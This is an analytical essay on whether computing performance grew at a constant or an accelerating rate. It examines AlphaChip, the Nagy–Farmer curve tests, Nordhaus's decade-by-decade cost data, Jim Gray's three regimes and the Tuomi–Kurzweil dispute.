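Engineers drew the layouts of early chips by hand. They now describe a circuit in code, and software converts the description into logic gates, places the gates on the chip and plans the wires between them. Other programs simulate the design before manufacturing. Nobody could lay out billions of transistors by hand, so computers do help engineers design better computers. But much of this help has gone into coping with the complexity of the chips. Between 1971 and 2014 the number of transistors per researcher had to grow by 28 percent a year just to keep Moore's law on schedule.

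AI could add to this by taking over decisions that engineers still make. The best-known attempt is Google's AlphaChip, which Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2021) introduced in *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*. They trained a neural network to place a chip's large blocks one at a time and rewarded it for short wires and little congestion. They reported that it took under six hours to produce layouts that matched or beat those of human engineers. Google later reported that AlphaChip's layouts used 3.2, 4.5 and 6.2 percent less wire than its engineers' layouts in three successive versions of its AI chip.

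Outside researchers have disputed the method's advantage. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, rebuilt the method and found that a commercial program and simulated annealing, an optimisation technique from the 1980s, generally did better on their test circuits. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* that the rebuilt version left out the training on earlier chips and used far less computing power. The reply weakens the comparison, because learning from earlier chips was central to the method, but it does not independently confirm the advantage. Outsiders cannot repeat Google's measurements on its own chips because the designs are private.

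AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, uses language models to propose changes to a program and automatic tests to select the ones that help. In one project, it removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit for a future Google chip. Google's engineers confirmed that the new circuit was correct, but according to DeepMind's white paper, ordinary design software also found the same saving at a later stage of the design process. AlphaEvolve's larger gains came from software. By Google's own figures, it recovered 0.7 percent of the company's computing capacity through better scheduling and cut the training time of its Gemini models by 1 percent.

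These gains are small next to the usual pace of improvement. If price-performance doubles every year, a gain of 1 percent equals about five days of progress, and a gain of 6 percent about a month. Shorter wires also don't translate directly into a faster or cheaper chip.

A better layout tool raises performance once. If AlphaChip's layouts are 6 percent better than an engineer's in two successive generations, both chips have the advantage, and the growth between them is the same as it would be without the tool. The growth rate rises only if the advantage keeps widening or if the tool shortens the time between generations. Cutting a two-year cycle by two months, for example, would raise a growth rate of 35 percent to 38 percent. But design is only part of the cycle. TSMC plans to start trial production of its A14 process in 2027 and volume production in 2028, and faster design software does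 not remove that wait.

### How one technology takes over from the next

Individual technologies slow down as they approach their limits, but a series of them can keep growing. Suppose that each new technology has a ceiling F times as high as the last and reaches it T years later. A line through the ceilings, called the envelope, then has an average growth rate of

g = ln F / T

If each new S-curve improves performance by the same factor F, and the curves arrive at the same interval T, their envelope grows exponentially at a rate of ln F / T, even though each curve slows to a halt. Tenfold improvements every ten years, for example, give a continuously compounded rate of 23 percent a year. Growth is superexponential only if ln F / T rises, so the improvements must get bigger or come closer together.

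How quickly the intervals shrink determines which superexponential curve results. The table shows how many years a given number of tenfold improvements takes if the first takes ten years.

| Improvements completed | Every interval 10 years | Intervals of 10, 5, 3.3, 2.5 years and so on | Each interval 20% shorter than the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 50 | 22.8 | 33.6 |
| 10 | 100 | 29.3 | 44.6 |
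| 100 | 1,000 | 51.9 | just under 50 |

In the middle column, the nth interval is ten years divided by n, so the envelope is close to a double exponential and performance stays finite at every date. In the last column, the infinitely many intervals add up to only 50 years, so the formula reaches infinity in year 50. New technologies arrive faster and faster in both columns, so knowing that they do is not enough to identify the curve.

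The intervals between computing's generations have not steadily shortened. From the first electromechanical machine in Nordhaus's data, in 1902, to the microprocessor in 1971, they were 37, 3, 14 and 15 years. Nothing has replaced the integrated circuit in the 55 years since then, so any acceleration in growth since 1971 must have come from changes within that generation.

The clock speed of personal computers rose from about 5 MHz in 1981 to 2 GHz in 2000, partly because smaller transistors used less power and so could switch faster without overheating. That relationship broke down as current began to leak through the tiny transistors, and clock speeds levelled off at about 3.5 GHz. Manufacturers began putting several processors on one chip instead, which speeds up a program only if its work can be divided between them. Many AI calculations suit this design because they apply the same operation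 to large amounts of data.

*What Next?*, a 1999 paper, says the industry had spent a century "inventing its way around each successive barrier". Such inventions can prevent a slowdown without necessarily raising the growth rate. When clock speeds stopped rising, for example, a new design replaced them as a source of growth.

A change of technology can still produce acceleration if the new technology improves faster than the old one. Suppose one technology doubles in performance every three years, and a rival starts out a thousand times worse but doubles every year. The rival catches up after about 15 years. Buyers who always choose the better technology then see the doubling time fall from three years to one, although neither technology has sped up. Performance follows a piecewise exponential, and its growth rate rises again only if a technology that improves even faster overtakes the rival.

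Rates of improvement differ enough between fields for this to matter. Singh and colleagues estimated rates for 1,757 fields of technology, ranging from 1.9 percent to 228.8 percent a year. They inferred most of these from patent citation patterns, because direct measurements exist for only about 30 fields. They also argue that S-curves describe only short stretches and that each field improves at a roughly constant rate over the long run. If they are right, lasting acceleration has to come from switching between fields.

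### Moore's law as a target

Chip progress may have been steady partly because companies planned for it. Moore's law gave chipmakers and their suppliers a shared timetable, so a company designing a new chip could expect the equipment to be ready in time. Falling behind meant losing customers to rivals. Each generation also had a clear goal, which was to shrink each side of a component to 71 percent of its old length so that twice as many would fit in the same area.

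*On Phenomenology of Complex Scientific Systems* derives exponential growth from engineers' improvement targets. If engineers aim to improve on the current product by m percent at each step, and succeed, performance after n steps is (1 + m/100)^n times its starting value. When the steps are equally long, this planning produces exponential growth regardless of how strong the feedback between computers and research is. A shared target can also slow progress, since a company that is on schedule has less reason to spend money on moving faster.

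Planning cannot be the whole explanation. Chipmakers could meet their targets because chips consist of vast numbers of similar parts that engineers can shrink together, whereas no target would make cars travel 1,600 miles on a gallon of petrol. Price-performance also improved for decades before Moore's law was proposed in 1965.

The timetable did not keep every measure of progress steady. Pillai (2013) finds that microprocessors improved faster for part of the period from 1971 to 2008 and then slowed down, and attributes these changes largely to new equipment from suppliers such as Nikon and ASML. The National Academies volume reports that the prices of leading chips fell faster from the mid-1990s, a pace it described as unlikely to last.

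A target would produce superexponential growth only if companies kept raising the goal or shortening the schedule, and costs limit both. TSMC plans to wait until 2030 to adopt the newest lithography machines, which print finer patterns on chips. Its chief executive, C. C. Wei, expects the technology to be mature by then and cheap enough for volume production.

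## The statistical test of six long data series

Feedback from research, sales and design tools could produce either steady or accelerating growth, so only historical data can show which occurred. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011) ran the fullest statistical test of those data in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*. They examined six series, most of them more than a century long, and rejected growth at a constant rate in all six. They could not determine which superexponential curve the series followed.

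### Koh and Magee's data

The six series come from the database that Koh and Magee published in 2006, which Muehlhauser and Rieber later used to check Kurzweil's chart. These are not Kurzweil's own data, so the test is a separate check on his claim, although some famous machines may appear in both collections. Koh and Magee divided information technology into three tasks and measured each in two ways, once as plain performance and once per dollar:

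| Task | Performance | Performance per dollar | Technologies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | Data per unit of volume | Data per dollar | Punched cards, magnetic tape, magnetic disks, optical disks |
| Transmission | Kilobits per second | Kilobits per second, per kilometre and dollar | Single, coaxial and optical cables |
| Calculation | Million instructions per second (MIPS) | MIPS per dollar | Mechanical calculators, then computers with vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits |

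Five of the six series start in the nineteenth century. Prices are in 2004 dollars. The database dates from 2006, so it does not cover the two decades since.

Both studies used only record-setting points, meaning machines that beat every earlier machine in the database. This excludes famous machines that were poor value, such as a wartime computer too expensive to set a record for speed per dollar. It also makes gaps in the data less harmful, because the researchers need to find only the best machine of each period. Nagy and colleagues left out one supercomputer from 2001 after Magee confirmed that its figures in the database were wrong.

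Koh and Magee had concluded that all six trends were roughly exponential. At a Santa Fe Institute workshop, Magee called such trends "noisy" exponentials (*Progress towards a “more useful theory” of Engineering Innovation*, 2008). He argued that technical capability accumulates, so each year's improvement is proportional to the level already reached, which corresponds to a feedback exponent of 1. In his view, Moore's 1965 prediction continued a trend that was already about fifty years old.

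A straight line can fit accelerating data very well, which is why two groups could interpret the same points so differently. Kurzweil's double exponential formula, which contains no noise, is an example. Its growth rate more than triples between 1900 and 2000, yet a straight line through the logarithms of its values accounts for 98 percent of their variation. A close fit to a straight line is therefore weak evidence against acceleration. The better test is whether a curve fits significantly better than the line.

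### A curve with an adjustable bend

Koh and Magee fitted their straight lines by ordinary linear regression. This method assumes that the true trend is straight on a logarithmic scale and that the errors are independent, have a constant typical size and follow a normal distribution. Nagy and colleagues examined the gaps between the points and the lines and found that the assumptions of a straight trend and independent errors did not hold for these data.

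To allow for a bend, they used a family of curves with a shape parameter, λ (lambda):

y = (1 + λ(α + βt))^(1/λ)

Here y is performance, t is the date, and α and β set the level and pace. As λ approaches 0, the formula turns into the exponential e^(α + βt). If λ is positive, growth is slower than exponential, and if λ is negative, the curve is a hyperbola that becomes infinite at a finite date.

This is the feedback equation in another form. Write u for the expression 1 + λ(α + βt), so that y = u^(1/λ) and u = y^λ. Differentiating with respect to time gives

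dy/dt = β·u^(1/λ − 1) = β·y^(1−λ)

The feedback exponent a is therefore 1 − λ, so testing whether λ is below zero is the same as testing whether a is above 1. An exponent of 2 corresponds to a λ of −1, which is close to the value in von Foerster's law of population. A negative λ does not by itself show that better computers caused the acceleration.

The doubling time on such a curve changes by 0.69·λ years per year. If λ is −0.1, for example, it shortens by about 25 days every year. Even a λ very close to zero can matter over a century. In Kurzweil's formula, the doubling time falls from 4.1 years in 1900 to 1.2 years in 2000, and a hyperbola with the same two doubling times has a λ of only −0.04.

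The errors needed a different treatment. If one technology is ahead of the trend this year, it will probably still be ahead next year, so two records set a year apart are not two independent pieces of evidence. Ordinary regression counts them as if they were, and so makes its estimates look more certain than they are. Nagy and colleagues let the correlation between two errors shrink with the time between them:

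correlation = e^(−|t − t′|/ρ)

ρ (rho) is the time over which the correlation between errors fades, and they estimated it separately for each series. If ρ were ten years, errors one year apart would have a correlation of 0.90, and errors thirty years apart 0.05. They tried three other formulas for the correlation and kept this one because it fitted best.

### Constant growth fails in all six series

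The estimate of λ was negative and statistically significant in every series. Nagy and colleagues therefore rejected exponential growth for storage, transmission and calculation, whether or not performance was measured per dollar. The result for calculations per dollar, the measure closest to Kurzweil's price-performance, supports his claim that doubling times shrank over the long run.

The fits also gave a date for each singularity, the point where the doubling time reaches zero, but the margins of error were too wide for the dates to mean anything. For example, the hyperbola with Kurzweil's doubling times for 1900 and 2000 becomes infinite around 2041, but changing the doubling time in 2000 from 1.2 years to 1.4 moves that date to 2052. Nobody can measure the doubling time of a noisy series precisely enough to distinguish between those two values.

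### The contest between curves

Rejecting the exponential leaves several candidates. Besides the hyperbola, Nagy and colleagues fitted Kurzweil's double exponential and a piecewise exponential with one break. For the double exponential they used

log y = ζ + e^(η + θt)

This has the same form as Kurzweil's formula, with ζ as the floor that he set at −11. For the piecewise exponential, they used the fitting procedure to set the break date, because Jurvetson had warned them that people can tell whatever story they like by choosing where to divide a series.

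A more flexible curve always fits at least as well as a simpler version of itself, so a fair comparison has to penalise flexibility. Nagy and colleagues preferred the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC:

BIC = k·ln n − 2·ln L

Here k is the number of free parameters, n is the number of data points, and L is the likelihood, or how probable the observed data are under the fitted curve. Lower scores are better. An extra parameter lowers the score only if it multiplies the likelihood by more than √n, which is about 6.3 for a series of 40 points.

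| Curve | Free parameters | Comparison with the hyperbola, by BIC |
|---|---|---|
| Piecewise exponential | 6 | Better in five series, worse in one (kilobits per second) |
| Hyperbola | 5 | |
| Double exponential | 5 | Better in two series, worse in four |

Two of the parameters in each row describe the errors. The exponential has only four parameters in total, but the tests rejected it in favour of both the hyperbola and the piecewise exponential.

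Nagy and colleagues judged the differences in score far too small to settle the ranking, and a related criterion with a lighter penalty gave similar results. The three curves lie almost on top of each other over the period with data, as the worked example with a 40-year series suggests they would.

Kurzweil's double exponential came third, though the evidence against it is slight. An abstract of the study in the blog post *singularity as phase transition* (2011) described the hyperbola as the better fit "more often than not", but the abstract of the finished paper omits the remark. The score was four to two. If the two curves were equally good and each comparison were a coin toss, a given curve would win at least four of the six about a third of the time. Nagy and colleagues acknowledge that the double exponential might give the best forecasts.

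Nagy and colleagues also doubted that the winning model, the piecewise exponential, would forecast well. Once a model allows one change of trend, they argue, nothing rules out another. That is a good reason not to extend the model into the future, but it is not evidence against a past break in the trend. Nordhaus had found such a break around the Second World War in his own data. Nagy and colleagues do not interpret the break dates in their fits as technological revolutions.

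The test of the piecewise exponential against the plain one has a weakness that the test of λ does not share. It uses a likelihood ratio to check whether two extra parameters, the break date and the change in growth rate, improve the fit by more than chance would. But if the growth rate never changed, there is no break date to estimate. The procedure then picks the date where random errors look most like a bend, and the usual form of the test overstates the significance of that bend. The evidence is therefore stronger for acceleration in general than for a sudden break.

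### Waiting for the last requirement

In an appendix to the paper, Nagy and colleagues offer an explanation of the curves that does not depend on computers helping to improve computers. They suppose that an innovation has many requirements, such as a material, a manufacturing process and a design, and can appear only when the last of them is ready.

Let F(t) be the probability that the innovation has arrived by date t. They assume that the cost of a unit of performance depends only on F, that it falls as F rises and is never negative, and that the costs of independent technologies add up. Independent probabilities multiply, so cost must be a function that turns multiplication into addition. Apart from a constant factor, the only one that meets these conditions is

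cost = −ln F(t)

Performance is 1 divided by cost. It is 0.2 when the probability of arrival is 1 percent, 1.4 at 50 percent and about 100 at 99 percent.

What happens next depends on how long the slowest requirements can take. For the latest of a large number of independent waiting times, statisticians have a standard result that allows three types of distribution, and each produces a different growth curve:

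| Waiting time for a single requirement | λ | Growth of performance |
|---|---|---|
| Very long delays are fairly common | above 0 | Slower than exponential |
| Long delays get rarer at a steady rate | 0 | Exponential |
| No delay can go beyond a fixed date | below 0 | Hyperbolic, infinite at that date |

A simple case shows how the hyperbola arises. Suppose that n requirements are each equally likely to be met at any moment between year 0 and year T. The probability that all of them are met by year t is (t/T)^n, and the cost is the negative logarithm of this probability, n·ln(T/t). Close to T, the cost is approximately n·(T − t)/T, which falls linearly to zero. Performance is the inverse of cost, so it follows a hyperbola with a feedback exponent of 2.

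If requirements instead have no deadline, and an unmet one has the same chance of being met in any year, the share still unmet shrinks as e^(−μt), where μ is the rate at which they are met. Cost therefore eventually shrinks at the same rate, and performance grows exponentially.

The mechanism therefore gives a hyperbola only if every requirement is certain to be met by a fixed date, which is the date of the singularity. This assumes the singularity without giving a reason why research should have such a deadline. The link between cost and probability is also hard to defend, because buyers pay for silicon and labour, not for how surprising an invention's timing was. Nagy and colleagues present the argument only as a possible explanation, but it is a useful counterexample because it produces all three kinds of growth without any feedback from computers to research.

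### How far to trust the acceleration

The six rejections are weaker evidence than six independent rejections would be. The series cover three tasks, each measured once by performance and once by performance per dollar, and many of the same machines, disks and cables presumably appear in both series for a task. An error in the speed of an early calculator, for example, would affect both.

The earliest points strongly influence the bend, but they are few and uncertain. The computer scientist Jim Gray, in *What Next?*, estimated that performance per dollar doubled every seven years from 1890 to 1960 and every 2.3 years from 1955 to 1985. At his first rate, computers would have improved about 140-fold between 1900 and 1950, whereas Kurzweil's formula gives about 120,000-fold. Both men concluded that growth had sped up, but their figures for those fifty years differ by almost three orders of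 magnitude. Fits without the earliest points would have shown how much of the bend depends on them, but Nagy and colleagues report none.

Using only record-setting machines can also create some apparent acceleration. The best of many machines tends to be better than the best of a few, and databases usually list more machines from recent decades. If the price-performance of machines on sale at the same time typically varies by a factor of three in either direction, the best of twenty is usually about four times as good as the best of two, even with the same technology. If coverage improved gradually, this fourfold gain would be spread over many decades and look like faster progress towards the end.

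Chance could also cause bends. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) treats each technology as a random walk with drift, in which progress has a constant average rate but a lucky year raises the level permanently. Such a series wanders away from its straight line and need not return. If annual growth varied with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, the middle of a hundred-year series would typically be a factor of 4.5 above or below a line joining its ends.

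The 2011 model partly covers this case, because errors that take a very long time to fade behave much like a random walk. But estimates from short series tend to understate how long errors last, which would exaggerate the significance of a bend.

None of these problems could easily explain a bend as large as the one in Kurzweil's formula, which is a factor of nearly 140 below the straight line in 1950. They matter much more for the choice between the double exponential and the hyperbola, because uneven coverage alone could produce a larger gap than the one between those curves in the first 40 years of the worked example. The data are good enough to show that the growth rate was not constant over the whole period, but probably not to show how it changed.

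### Checks against later data

Nagy and colleagues consider the main limitation of their work to be that they fitted and judged the curves on the same data. An example from Magee's talk illustrates the danger. A logistic curve fitted to the data in Moore's 1965 article levels off at fewer than 10,000 components per chip, but the actual number was about a billion by 2008.

They announced a larger study that would test forecasts against data left out of the fit. That study, by Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), covered no technology for more than 39 years. Farmer and Lafond ran similar tests on 53 technologies and found forecast errors about as large as the random walk predicts.

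Singh and colleagues cite that result as rigorous proof that long-term trends are random walks around an exponential. The evidence is weaker than that, because slow acceleration hardly shows in a short forecast. In Kurzweil's formula, the growth rate takes 57 years to double. Suppose a technology accelerates at that pace and is now growing at 50 percent a year. A forecaster who extends the average rate of the past ten years will expect a 111-fold gain over the next ten, but the actual gain will be 204-fold. The forecast is off by less than a factor of two, and estimates for a single old machine can differ by that much.

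Magee continued to favour exponentials. *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance* (Magee, Basnet and colleagues, 2014) examined 28 fields of technology and found that a straight line on a logarithmic scale fitted all of them well. This shows that a constant growth rate is a good working description over the periods for which most fields have data. It doesn't rule out gradual acceleration, because a straight line also fits Kurzweil's double exponential well.

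Muehlhauser and Rieber extended Koh and Magee's data to about 2014, which is the closest there is to an update of the 2011 test, although they drew charts and did not run a formal test. They found that calculations per dollar had grown steadily and that the cost of storing data on hard disks had fallen exponentially for about thirty years, until floods in Thailand destroyed several disk factories in October 2011. Prices rose and then stayed fairly flat.

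The thirty years before the flood are more informative than the few years after it, which are a poor test of a trend that covers more than a century. If storage per dollar grew at a steady rate from the early 1980s, most of the acceleration in the long series must have happened earlier, perhaps during the change from punched cards to magnetic storage.

Growth in computer memory capacity slowed without any such accident. For about twenty years, manufacturers released DRAM chips with four times the capacity every three years, equivalent to doubling every 18 months. From 1998 the doubling time was two years, and between 2006 and 2010 capacity doubled only once. The 2011 test did not include DRAM among its storage technologies, so this slowdown does not directly contradict the result, but it shows that the choice of technologies can determine whether growth in storage seems to speed up or slow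 down.

Growth in processor speed slowed too. According to the National Academies' *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011), scores on the SPEC benchmarks rose by more than 50 percent a year until about 2004 and more slowly after that. The blog post *relative performance of computers since the 1990s* (2026), which uses a different sample of machines, finds that the slowdown has continued, with annual growth falling from 26 percent on the 1992 version of the benchmark to 10.5 percent on the 2017 version. Koh and Magee's series for calculation also includes supercomputers, which can get faster by using more processors, so it could have kept rising quickly even as growth in the speed of single processors slowed.

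A direct test would add the records set since 2006 to all six series and compare them with the curves Nagy and colleagues originally fitted. None of these later studies does that, although twenty more years of data could separate the curves much better than the original series did. In the worked example, the hyperbola and the piecewise exponential differ by at most a factor of 2.3 for the first 40 years, but by year 60 the hyperbola is more than nine times as high.

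## Steady acceleration or a single break in the 1940s

A test on a century of data will reject constant growth whether the growth rate rose a little every year or jumped once and then stayed roughly the same. Nordhaus's data are well suited to distinguishing the two cases because they include enough post-war machines to estimate a growth rate for each decade. They show a large jump around 1944 and no steady rise after it.

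### Growth decade by decade

Nordhaus collected price and performance figures for 253 devices, from pencil and paper to the personal computers of 2006. He rated their speed on a scale where a person calculating by hand scores 1, and worked out the cost of computing with each in 2006 dollars. A million seconds of hand calculation, or 278 hours of work, cost $458. By 2006 a computer could do the same work for about $6 × 10⁻¹¹, roughly one seven-trillionth of the cost.

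To find out when the cost fell, he fitted a spline to 235 observations. The spline is a chain of straight lines on a logarithmic scale, whose slope could change every ten years from 1945 to 1995. The table compares his results with the average growth rates in Kurzweil's 2005 formula. All the rates are logarithmic.

| Period | Fall in cost per year (Nordhaus) | Time for cost to halve | Growth per year (Kurzweil's formula) |
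|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6% | 116 years | 23% (from 1900) |
| 1945–1955 | 45% | 18 months | 31% |
| 1955–1965 | 43% | 20 months | 35% |
| 1965–1975 | 36% | 23 months | 40% |
| 1975–1985 | 22% | 3.2 years | 45% |
| 1985–1995 | 74% | 11 months | 51% |
| 1995–2006 | 61% | 14 months | 58% |

The margin of error for the rate of progress before 1945 includes zero and reaches only about 2.6 percent a year. When Nordhaus instead compares the typical machine of each era, he estimates somewhat faster early progress of around 3 percent a year, about the same as productivity growth in the economy as a whole.

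He dated the break with a Chow test, which checks whether a trend has the same coefficients before and after a given year. The most likely year was 1944, although the neighbouring years fit almost as well. He attributed the break to the move from mechanical calculators to the ancestors of modern computers, with stored programs, relays and vacuum tubes all arriving within a few years.

Computing speed jumped before the cost of a calculation fell steeply. The typical machine of the 1940s was 94 times as fast as that of 1900–1939, but its calculations were only 3.6 times cheaper, because the new machines were so expensive. Cost fell steeply between the 1940s and the 1950s.

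Nordhaus switches from addition speed to broader measures of performance at about the time of the break, which is one reason to doubt its date. But a bad link between two measures can only shift the level of a series once. It can't make costs fall by 45 percent a year for the next decade. He also found that his index grew at almost the same rate as addition speed alone between 1900 and 1978, so the break does not seem to come from the change of measure. That check ends too early to cover the acceleration of 1985, which also coincides with new benchmarks.

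Only the changes in 1945 and 1985 are statistically significant. Both are accelerations, and each is more than six times its standard error. The standard errors may be too small, since machines from the same period tend to fall on the same side of a trend, but probably not by enough to make either change insignificant. The slowdown from 45 to 22 percent, which Nordhaus could not explain, is less certain because it builds up over three changes, none significant by itself.

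### Acceleration without a smooth curve

Kurzweil was right that growth sped up over the century. By Nordhaus's figures, it sped up even more than the 2005 formula implies: the growth rate rose from almost nothing to 61 percent a year, while in the formula it rises from 17 to 62 percent over the same period. But the largest lasting change came in the 1940s, and four of the five changes between post-war periods were slowdowns.

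Under the double exponential in Kurzweil's 2001 essay, computing performance should grow faster each decade. The actual growth rate was less than half the formula's value between 1975 and 1985, then almost 50% above it in the next decade. A double exponential cannot produce a slow decade followed by the fastest one on record.

The pre-war figures are also evidence against the idea that growing sales are enough to speed up progress. Manufacturers had built about 1,500 calculating machines by 1890 and 910,000 by 1920, so cumulative output doubled more than nine times. At the learning rate that Irwin and Klenow found for memory chips, this would have cut costs by 87 percent. Yet a calculation typically cost only 37 percent less between 1900 and 1939 than in the late nineteenth century. Operators' wages may be part of the reason. The typical late nineteenth-century machine took 43 hours to do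 a million seconds' worth of hand calculation, and Nordhaus puts the total cost at 53 hours of wages, so most of the money seems to have gone to the operator.

After the war, computing became far more plentiful, but its growth rate changed much less. Nordhaus estimates that the computing power available per hour of work in the United States rose from a thousandth of a unit in 1900 to about one unit by the middle of the century and about a trillion by 2005. The growth rate of price-performance rose by about a third, from 45 percent in 1945–1955 to 61 percent in 1995–2006. If the extra computing had caused that whole rise, the feedback exponent would be about 1.01, barely above the value of 1 that gives exponential growth.

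### Why a smooth curve fits a broken line

A smooth curve can fit such data well even if the growth rate changed only once. Suppose that a quantity does not grow until 1945, then grows tenfold every five years, or about 58 percent a year. The table compares this quantity with the double exponential that passes through its values in 1900, 1960 and 2000.

| Year | 1900 | 1920 | 1940 | 1960 | 1980 | 2000 |
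|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One break in 1945 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 10 million | 100 billion |
| Double exponential | 1 | 3 | 25 | 1,000 | 740,000 | 100 billion |

With one data point every ten years, the double exponential accounts for 96 percent of the variation in the logarithms. Its growth rate doubles every 24 years, although the real growth rate changed only in 1945. The curve is furthest off at the break, by a factor of 52. That is less than the distance between two ticks on a chart like Jurvetson's, where the ticks are a factor of 100 apart.

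Good data from the 1930s and 1940s would show the break, but Nordhaus has few reliable figures from before 1940. If most of the data points come from later decades, they largely determine the fitted curve, and missing the break worsens the fit only slightly. The double exponential also has an adjustable floor, so it can flatten out at whatever level fits the few early machines.

The curves for the real figures are also hard to tell apart on a chart. If Kurzweil's formula and Nordhaus's spline start from the same level in 1945, they never differ by more than a factor of about eight up to 2006, while price-performance rises more than a hundred-billion-fold on both. Their growth rates differ by a factor of two in some decades, but the difference is hardly visible across so many orders of magnitude.

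Between 1900 and 1945, the formula gives a gain of about 25,000 times and the spline a gain of 30 percent. The formula appears to start much too low, judging by the Burroughs adding machine of 1909. That machine made a clerk six times as fast, and on Nordhaus's scale the work of six clerks equals about 0.04 instructions per second. The formula gives 0.00005 calculations per second per $1,000 for that year, so a machine of that speed would have cost $800,000. Offices cannot have paid anything close to that, because manufacturers built about 120,000 calculators between 1901 and 1910. The conversion from additions to instructions is rough, but hardly rough enough to explain such a price.

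A starting value that is too low makes growth before the war look much faster than it was. This helps make a flat stretch followed by a sharp break look like a smooth curve.

### Jim Gray's three regimes

In *What Next?*, Jim Gray read the record of computing performance as three straight lines. He defined performance as operations per second times the number of bits in each operation, and divided it by the price of a system over three years. His data came from Moravec and the computer engineers Larry Roberts and Gordon Bell.

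| Gray's regime | Doubling time | Growth per year | Nordhaus's average for the same years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before transistors, 1890–1960 | 7 years | 10% | 10% |
| Separate electronic components, 1955–1985 | 2.3 years | 30% | 33% |
| Chips with very many transistors, from 1985 | 1 year | 69% | 67% (to 2006) |

The averages agree well, even though Gray and Nordhaus chose different measures and dates. But Gray's sequence looks like steady acceleration, while Nordhaus's spline has a jump, a slowdown and another jump.

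Much of the difference comes from where Gray divides the series. His pre-transistor line runs from 1890 to 1960, across Nordhaus's break. In the spline, the 10 percent average for those years combines 55 years of almost no progress with 15 years of growth above 40 percent, so Gray's doubling time of seven years may not describe any actual period. Similarly, his line for 1955–1985 averages out the slowdown.

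Part of the apparent speed-up after 1985 may come from better software. Elsewhere in the lecture, Gray attributes the yearly doubling since 1985 to improvements of 60 percent a year in hardware and 40 percent in software. At that rate, hardware performance alone would double every 18 months.

### The case for smooth acceleration

A defender of the smooth curve can point out that Nordhaus's results also depend on the dates he chooses. A piecewise curve can fit any data if it has enough breaks. When Nordhaus divides the post-war years at 1980, cost falls by 37 percent a year before that date and by 64 percent a year after it. The pre-war rate was 0.6 percent, so the decline gets faster from each period to the next, with no slow decade.

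This objection is strong against reading much into each row of the spline, but weaker against the break in the 1940s. Nordhaus used a statistical test to date that break, and any reasonable division of his series leaves a long flat stretch before the war. Nagy and colleagues also used their procedure to choose the date, and a break scored slightly better in most of their series.

The slow decade could also partly reflect which machines are in the sample. In Nordhaus's data, the typical 1980s machine has half as much memory as the typical 1970s machine and is only twice as fast. Memory technology did not get worse, so the sample probably shifted from large computers to small ones. If the early small machines were poor value, the spline understates progress before 1985 and overstates it afterwards.

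A more ambitious defence is that acceleration happens through breaks. Kurzweil argues that as a technology approaches its limits, pressure to replace it grows, and the shift to a new S-curve keeps the overall trend going. On this view, the break around 1944 is the arrival of electronics, and the double exponential describes the average of many such steps.

If so, other new technologies should also have raised the growth rate, and mostly they did not. Transistors entered computers between 1953 and 1956 and the microprocessor appeared in 1971, but growth in the spline slows slightly at 1955, 1965 and 1975. The growth rate jumped in 1985 without a new kind of machine. Nordhaus stresses that progress in the last three decades he studied was within one architecture, dating from 1946, on chips descended from Intel's first microprocessor.

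The best reply is that a new technology can take years to have an effect. Gordon Moore recalled that microprocessors only began selling in large numbers around 1983, so the jump of 1985 could plausibly be their delayed effect. If so, there were two upward steps in a century, about 40 years apart, one from electronics and one from the microprocessor. Two steps are too few to show whether such steps are coming closer together, and Kurzweil's figures for 2005 to 2023, which have a doubling time of 16 months, show no third step.

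### The exchange between Tuomi and Kurzweil

By 2002, people were applying Moore's law to computing power and prices as well as transistor counts, usually with a doubling time of 18 months. The innovation theorist Ilkka Tuomi checked these versions against historical data in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* and concluded that none had ever held.

| Measure | Tuomi's findings |
|---|---|
| Transistors on Intel processors | Doubled about every 22 months in the first decade, 33 months after the 80386 of the 1980s, and 54 months from the Pentium to the Pentium II |
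| Instructions per second, Intel processors | Doubled about every three years from 1971 to the early 1990s, with no increase for three and a half years from 1982 |
| Quality-adjusted prices of desktop computers | Fell 18% a year in 1976–1989, 34% in 1989–1994 and 41% in 1994–1999 |
| Prices of memory chips | Fell 41% a year in 1974–1979, 37% in 1980–1985 and 19% in 1986–1996 |

His simplest test started from the 2,250 transistors on Intel's first microprocessor in 1971. Doubling every 18 months would have put about 1.4 billion more transistors on a chip by 2000 than the 42 million on a Pentium 4. A two-year doubling time came much closer, but the actual counts still moved irregularly around the trend. They rose quickly in the late 1990s mainly because Intel put more memory on the same chip as the processor.

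Tuomi took his price data from studies that adjust for quality by estimating what buyers pay for features such as memory and processor speed. Around 1990 these studies estimated that computer prices were falling by 20 to 30 percent a year. He converted this into halving times of 45 and 32 months, but those are the doubling times for growth of 20 and 30 percent. Prices falling by 20 percent a year halve in 37 months, and at 30 percent they halve in 23. Both times are still longer than 18 months, so correcting the mistake weakens his conclusion but doesn't overturn it.

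Price studies of this kind also measure something different from Kurzweil's chart. Nordhaus found that the cost of a calculation fell by 51 to 58 percent a year in periods when official indexes for computers fell by only 18 to 31 percent. He attributes the gap to official indexes being based on a computer's features rather than its speed at completing a task, and to buyers paying for much besides calculation. In 2005, for example, the processor in an $809 Dell computer cost $218. Tuomi could therefore be right about computer prices while Kurzweil was right about the price of calculation.

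Tuomi's figures give mixed evidence of acceleration. Growth in transistor counts slowed until the late 1990s, and memory prices fell more slowly over time, which counts against a general speed-up. Desktop prices fell faster, with the halving time shrinking from 42 months to 16. Tuomi suggested that easier credit and faster memory on the processor chip might explain part of this. He also cited an estimate by the economist Ariel Pakes that desktop prices fell by only 17 percent a year between 1995 and 2000, so even this speed-up was uncertain.

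The disagreement became public when KurzweilAI's *Kurzweil debates ‘law of accelerating returns’ with Denton, Tuomi* (2003) announced that Kurzweil and Tuomi would debate at that year's Accelerating Change conference. In a reply to Tuomi's criticisms, quoted by Muehlhauser and Rieber, Kurzweil compared two computers he had used. One, at MIT in 1967, cost several million dollars and ran 250,000 instructions per second. The other, which he had recently bought for $2,000, ran a billion. Kurzweil wrote that if Tuomi was right, these machines had never existed, and he accused Tuomi of trying to "prove that the world of information technology is flat (i.e., linear)".

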